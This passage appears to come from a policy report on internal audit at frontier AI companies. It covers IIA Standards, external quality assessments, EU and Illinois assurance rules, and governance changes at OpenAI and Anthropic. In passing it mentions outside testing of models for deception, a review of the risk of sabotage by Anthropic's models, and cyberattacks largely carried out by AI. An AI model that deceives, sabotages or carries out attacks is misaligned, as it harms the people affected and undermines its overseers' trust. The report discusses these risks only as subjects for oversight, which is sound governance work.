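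According to Schuett, the main weaknesses of the proposal are that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practice. An external quality assessment is partly a check on capture. It helps much less with the auditors' ability to recognize bad practice, because the assessor may know even less about AI than they do.

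The term "internal audit" causes confusion in this field because people also use it for any audit that a company does on itself, such as a safety team's tests of its own company's model. Such a team is not the internal audit function that Schuett means, and an external quality assessment would not cover it.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn the idea into a set of practical choices. They divide the possible subjects into three levels:

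| Level | What the auditors would examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid, and whether safeguards block harmful outputs | Quickly | Scarce AI safety specialists |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, protection of the model's weights | Moderately | Mostly ordinary IT and security audit skills |
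| Governance | Who decides on a release, who can override that decision, what the board hears | Slowly | Mostly ordinary governance audit skills |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Gomez and colleagues argue that each level needs the others. Auditors who look only at governance might find good policies at a company whose technical controls fail. In 2017, for example, staff at the credit bureau Equifax left known software flaws unpatched despite documented procedures.

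The preferred staffing model is a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, so the most sensitive material could stay with employees. Full outsourcing looks more independent, but the company has to share more secrets, and the provider may want to sell it consulting. Staff who move from the safety team to internal audit know the subject, but should not audit controls they recently designed.

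A new function may also change its staffing between assessments. Gomez and colleagues cite the British bank Monzo, which moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a mainly in-house team between 2018 and 2024. A company that made this change after an assessment could still cite a report about people who no longer did the work.

### What European and Illinois rules require

Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers assurance in Commitment 8. Under this commitment, Gomez and colleagues explain, a developer must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from its most capable models. The results must go to the management body or an equivalent, such as the board.

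The Code lets the developer decide how to organize and staff this work. Internal audit is an obvious candidate, and Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper partly to show how it could do the job. But a developer could apparently give the responsibility to another group that has never adopted the IIA's Standards. Signing the Code therefore does not show that a company has an internal audit function, let alone that anyone will assess one.

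Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will examine the developer, not its internal auditors. A developer with independent, competent internal auditors could still do badly, perhaps because managers ignored what the auditors told them, and a developer whose chief financial officer controls internal audit could pass.

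An Illinois auditor may want to save time by using the internal audit function's tests, as financial auditors sometimes do, and would then have a reason to examine the function's independence every year.

### Five years at an AI developer

An internal audit function that adopts the Standards in December 2026 need not have its first external assessment until December 2031. Gomez and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. The table shows how many releases would fit into those five years at that rate.

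| Date | Event | Major releases since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The function adopts the Standards | 0 |
| December 2027 | First annual confirmation of independence to the board is due | 3 |
| During 2028 | Annual independent audits begin in Illinois | 3 to 6 |
| December 2030 | Start of the year from which the assessor would probably select audit files | 13 |
| December 2031 | First external assessment is due | 16 |
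| December 2036 | Second external assessment is due | 33 |

The 110-day figure is about two years old. If releases now come every 60 days, there would be about 30 in the first five years. At either rate, most of the related audits would be too old for the assessor's sample. The internal audit function could still claim to conform with the Standards throughout that period.

Frequent releases alone do not make an assessment of independence out of date, since the chief audit executive's reporting line can stay the same through all 16 releases. They matter more for the audit plan and the auditors' skills. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubles every six months. If that continued for five years, computing power would grow about a thousandfold, and an auditor's training from 2026 would be of limited use in 2031.

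Changes in governance affect independence more directly, and developers have made several since the autumn of 2025. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring left its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. Alphabet set up its risk committee in the same month. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft for a share listing in June 2026 but had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public in November.

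If an assessor had finished a review of internal audit at OpenAI in September 2025, the report would have described a corporate structure that OpenAI replaced a month later. The five-year rule would not require another review until September 2030.

OpenAI's new structure would also make it hard for an assessor to say who the board is. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, says that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the for-profit company. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, and one of those two joined in September 2026. The company's board has investors to consider, while the Foundation's main duty is to its charitable mission. If internal audit found that a team had skipped a safety test to meet a launch date, it would matter which board heard about it and whether anyone on that board had only the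 Foundation's interests to protect.

### What an assessment could support

Suppose a developer's safety framework forbids releasing a model until testers have finished a set of trials on whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Internal audit decides to check whether staff followed this rule for one release. Two years later, an external assessor picks the audit file for review.

The assessor could learn from the usual documents and interviews whom the auditors report to and whether they could discuss the finding with the audit committee alone. The file would show what evidence the auditors asked for and what they received.

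Restrictions on internal auditors' access are harder to interpret at an AI developer than at most companies. Internal auditors normally expect to see any record they need, but a developer has good reasons to restrict who can see model weights or the details of its defences. If the security team refused to hand over the logs of the cyberattack trials, this could be interference or sensible caution. The assessor could ask whether the team offered another way to check the same facts, such as reading the logs on a secure computer under supervision, and whether other employees with a similar need got access.

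Gomez and colleagues give an example of such a compromise. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. A company that can arrange this for an outside group would need a good explanation for refusing its own auditors something similar.

If access remains too limited, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. An assessor can check the audit report for both disclosures. A report that includes them is better evidence of independence than one with a confident conclusion based on a summary written by the team under audit.

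| What an outsider may want to know | What an assessment could contribute |
|---|---|
| Does the chief audit executive answer to the board? | Good evidence about the formal arrangement, and some about pay and dismissal if the assessor looked |
| Do the auditors get the evidence they request? | Some evidence, from the requests in the sampled files |
| Does the audit plan cover the main safety risks? | Evidence that the plan follows the function's own risk assessment, which may be wrong |
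| Can the auditors judge a technical test of a model? | Evidence of training and experience, but little about skill unless the assessor has it too |
| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | Only indirect evidence, and only if internal audit examined the question |
| Is a particular claim about a model's safety true? | Almost nothing |

The last answer follows from how far the assessor is from the model. In the example, the testers measured what the model could do, and only they tried to make it attack anything. The auditors checked whether the testers finished the trials before the release, and the assessor checked whether the auditors did their work properly. All three could follow their rules and the model could still be dangerous if the trials were too easy.

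An assessment also cannot show how a company will behave under pressure it has not yet faced. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. Internal auditors could check who has that authority on paper and whether anyone has overruled that person. If nobody has yet tried to pause a profitable release, neither the auditors nor an assessor would have much to examine.

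### Do the Standards on planning and competence close the gap?

The Standards give an assessor some grounds for objecting to an audit plan that ignores safety. Under Standard 9.4, the chief audit executive must explain to the board why the plan leaves out any high-risk area. A developer that tells the public its models could help someone build a biological weapon would find it awkward to rate the same risk as low in its audit papers, and an assessor could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about AI.

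But the function can rate the risk as high and still not audit it, if it gives the board a reason. The most likely reason is that someone else already covers the subject. The Standards encourage internal auditors to coordinate with other providers of assurance, which Schuett also recommends, because otherwise several teams may do the same work while leaving gaps. A chief audit executive could point to the safety team's tests and to outside evaluators such as METR, a research organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities. A plan to spend the year auditing payroll and cloud security instead could then conform with Standard 9.4.

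However, according to Gomez and colleagues, there is little evidence that outside assurance covers a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework, and it largely excludes risks from using a model inside the company before release. The board might believe that outside evaluators had covered these subjects when they had only tested the model they were given. An assessor could find this gap by asking for a list of the main safety risks showing who last checked each one and when. The Standards do not specifically require this.

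Another difficulty is that threats can change faster than an annual audit plan. The IIA's guidance recommends reviewing the risk assessment quarterly, but only an annual review is required. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic described humans as closely directing cyberattacks that used its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An annual plan written that summer would have relied on an outdated view of the threat for most of the year it covered. The auditors could respond with short unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks, but an assessor who compared the plan with an equally old risk assessment would find that they matched.

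The rules on competence are also fairly flexible. Standard 3.1 lets auditors take on work if they have the necessary skills or can obtain them. In its advertisement, OpenAI similarly asks for knowledge of AI risks or a demonstrated ability to develop it quickly. It also wants 12 to 15 years or more of experience in cybersecurity, technology audit or a related field. Someone with that background should be able to judge whether access controls work or monitoring staff respond to alerts. They would need different knowledge to judge whether a test of a model's ability to deceive people is valid, and experts disagree about such tests.

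Under the Standards, an internal audit function that lacks this knowledge can hire specialists, decline the engagement, or tell the board that its resources are insufficient. An assessor can check which it chose. But an ordinary assessor probably cannot recognize an auditor who mistakenly thinks they understand a test. The working papers would contain a plan, evidence and a conclusion, and might earn a good grade even if the conclusion was wrong.

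The Standards narrow the gap most for audits of governance and systems, where existing audit skills apply, and much less for audits of the models themselves. An outsider should ask which kinds of audit the internal audit function completed before relying on any grade for planning or competence.

### Terms an outsider could ask for

A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could ask a developer for more than the Standards require. An ordinary shareholder has less influence, particularly at Anthropic, where the co-founders' company can outvote everyone else on most matters.

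An early first assessment would shorten the longest gap in the timeline. If the function adopted the Standards in December 2026, a deadline of December 2028 would give it two years to complete some audits. The company would have to pay the assessor three years earlier and find staff time in the same year as the first Illinois audit. It would probably object that a new function will be rated poorly for unfinished manuals and short records, and that the function could then no longer claim to conform. This is a fair objection to an early overall rating, but a weaker one to an early assessment of independence, because the reporting line, pay arrangements and access to the audit committee exist from the first day. A reasonable compromise would be an outside review of only the nine governance standards in 2028 and the full assessment by 2031. The shorter review would not satisfy Standard 8.4, but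 it would cover what an outsider most needs to know.

Once the assessment exists, the company could publish the grade for Standard 7.1 and the assessor's comments at almost no expense. It may object that the report is confidential, but it can negotiate that with the assessor. It may also object that a partial grade would invite shareholder lawsuits. The legal risk is more serious for a listed company, and it could also make an assessor reluctant to give a partial grade.

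Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold this grade. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors use by how much harm its misuse could cause. They rate organization charts and governance policies as the least sensitive, and technical material such as weights and system logs as the most sensitive. Comments on who appoints the chief audit executive belong in the least sensitive group. The company could remove any sentence that described a security weakness and publish the rest.

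A lenient assessor would be less likely if someone other than management made the choice. The audit committee could run the selection, with the chief audit executive limited to advising on who is qualified. This would take some of the directors' time, and they might need to pay for separate advice. Anthropic may have a precedent for going further. According to *The Filing*, a blog post about the company's governance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the selection of outside reviewers for the company's reports on risk. That power could extend to the internal audit assessor. At OpenAI, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board could approve the choice.

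The company would probably reply that directors and trustees have more important things to do, and that it must control which outsiders enter its offices. It could keep a right to reject an assessor on security grounds, as long as it gave the reason to whoever chooses the assessor. Without that condition, management could reject assessors until it got the one it wanted.

AI expertise on the assessor's team is probably the most expensive term. OpenAI offers $342,000 to $380,000 a year plus shares for its technology audit leader, and few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Many of those who know the models well have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or sell evaluations to one, so the team would need to disclose more conflicts than usual. The specialist might need only a few days to read the risk assessment, look for missing subjects, and check whether the conclusions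 in two or three technical audits follow from the evidence, and would not have to repeat any tests.

Secrecy is a more reasonable objection here, because a specialist who reads audits of a developer's safeguards could learn how to get around them or carry ideas to a competitor. The company could keep the files on its own premises, limit the specialist's time with them and record which ones the specialist opens. It could also offer written answers instead of files, but the assessor would then learn less. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions instead of inspecting the underlying evidence. METR said where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. An assessor who relies on a company's answers should do the same, so that readers know which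 conclusions depend on the company's word.

Reassessment after major changes would prevent a developer from relying on a favourable report about arrangements that no longer exist, but "major change" is hard to define. If every important model release counted, a developer could need three assessments a year. Its auditors would then spend more time with assessors than on audits, and the company would be right to refuse. The trigger should be a change that affects whom the auditors answer to, such as a new corporate structure, a new reporting line, the departure of the chief audit executive before the end of a term, or the outsourcing of most of the audit work.

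The reassessment could also be short. An assessor who already knew the company might need only to read the new charter and pay letter and interview the chief audit executive and the audit committee chair. The company may still object that lawyers will argue about what counts as a change, so the agreement should list the changes that trigger a reassessment and set a deadline, perhaps six months. Under those terms, OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 would have led to a new review by April 2026, but the appointment of one more director in September 2026 would not lead to one.
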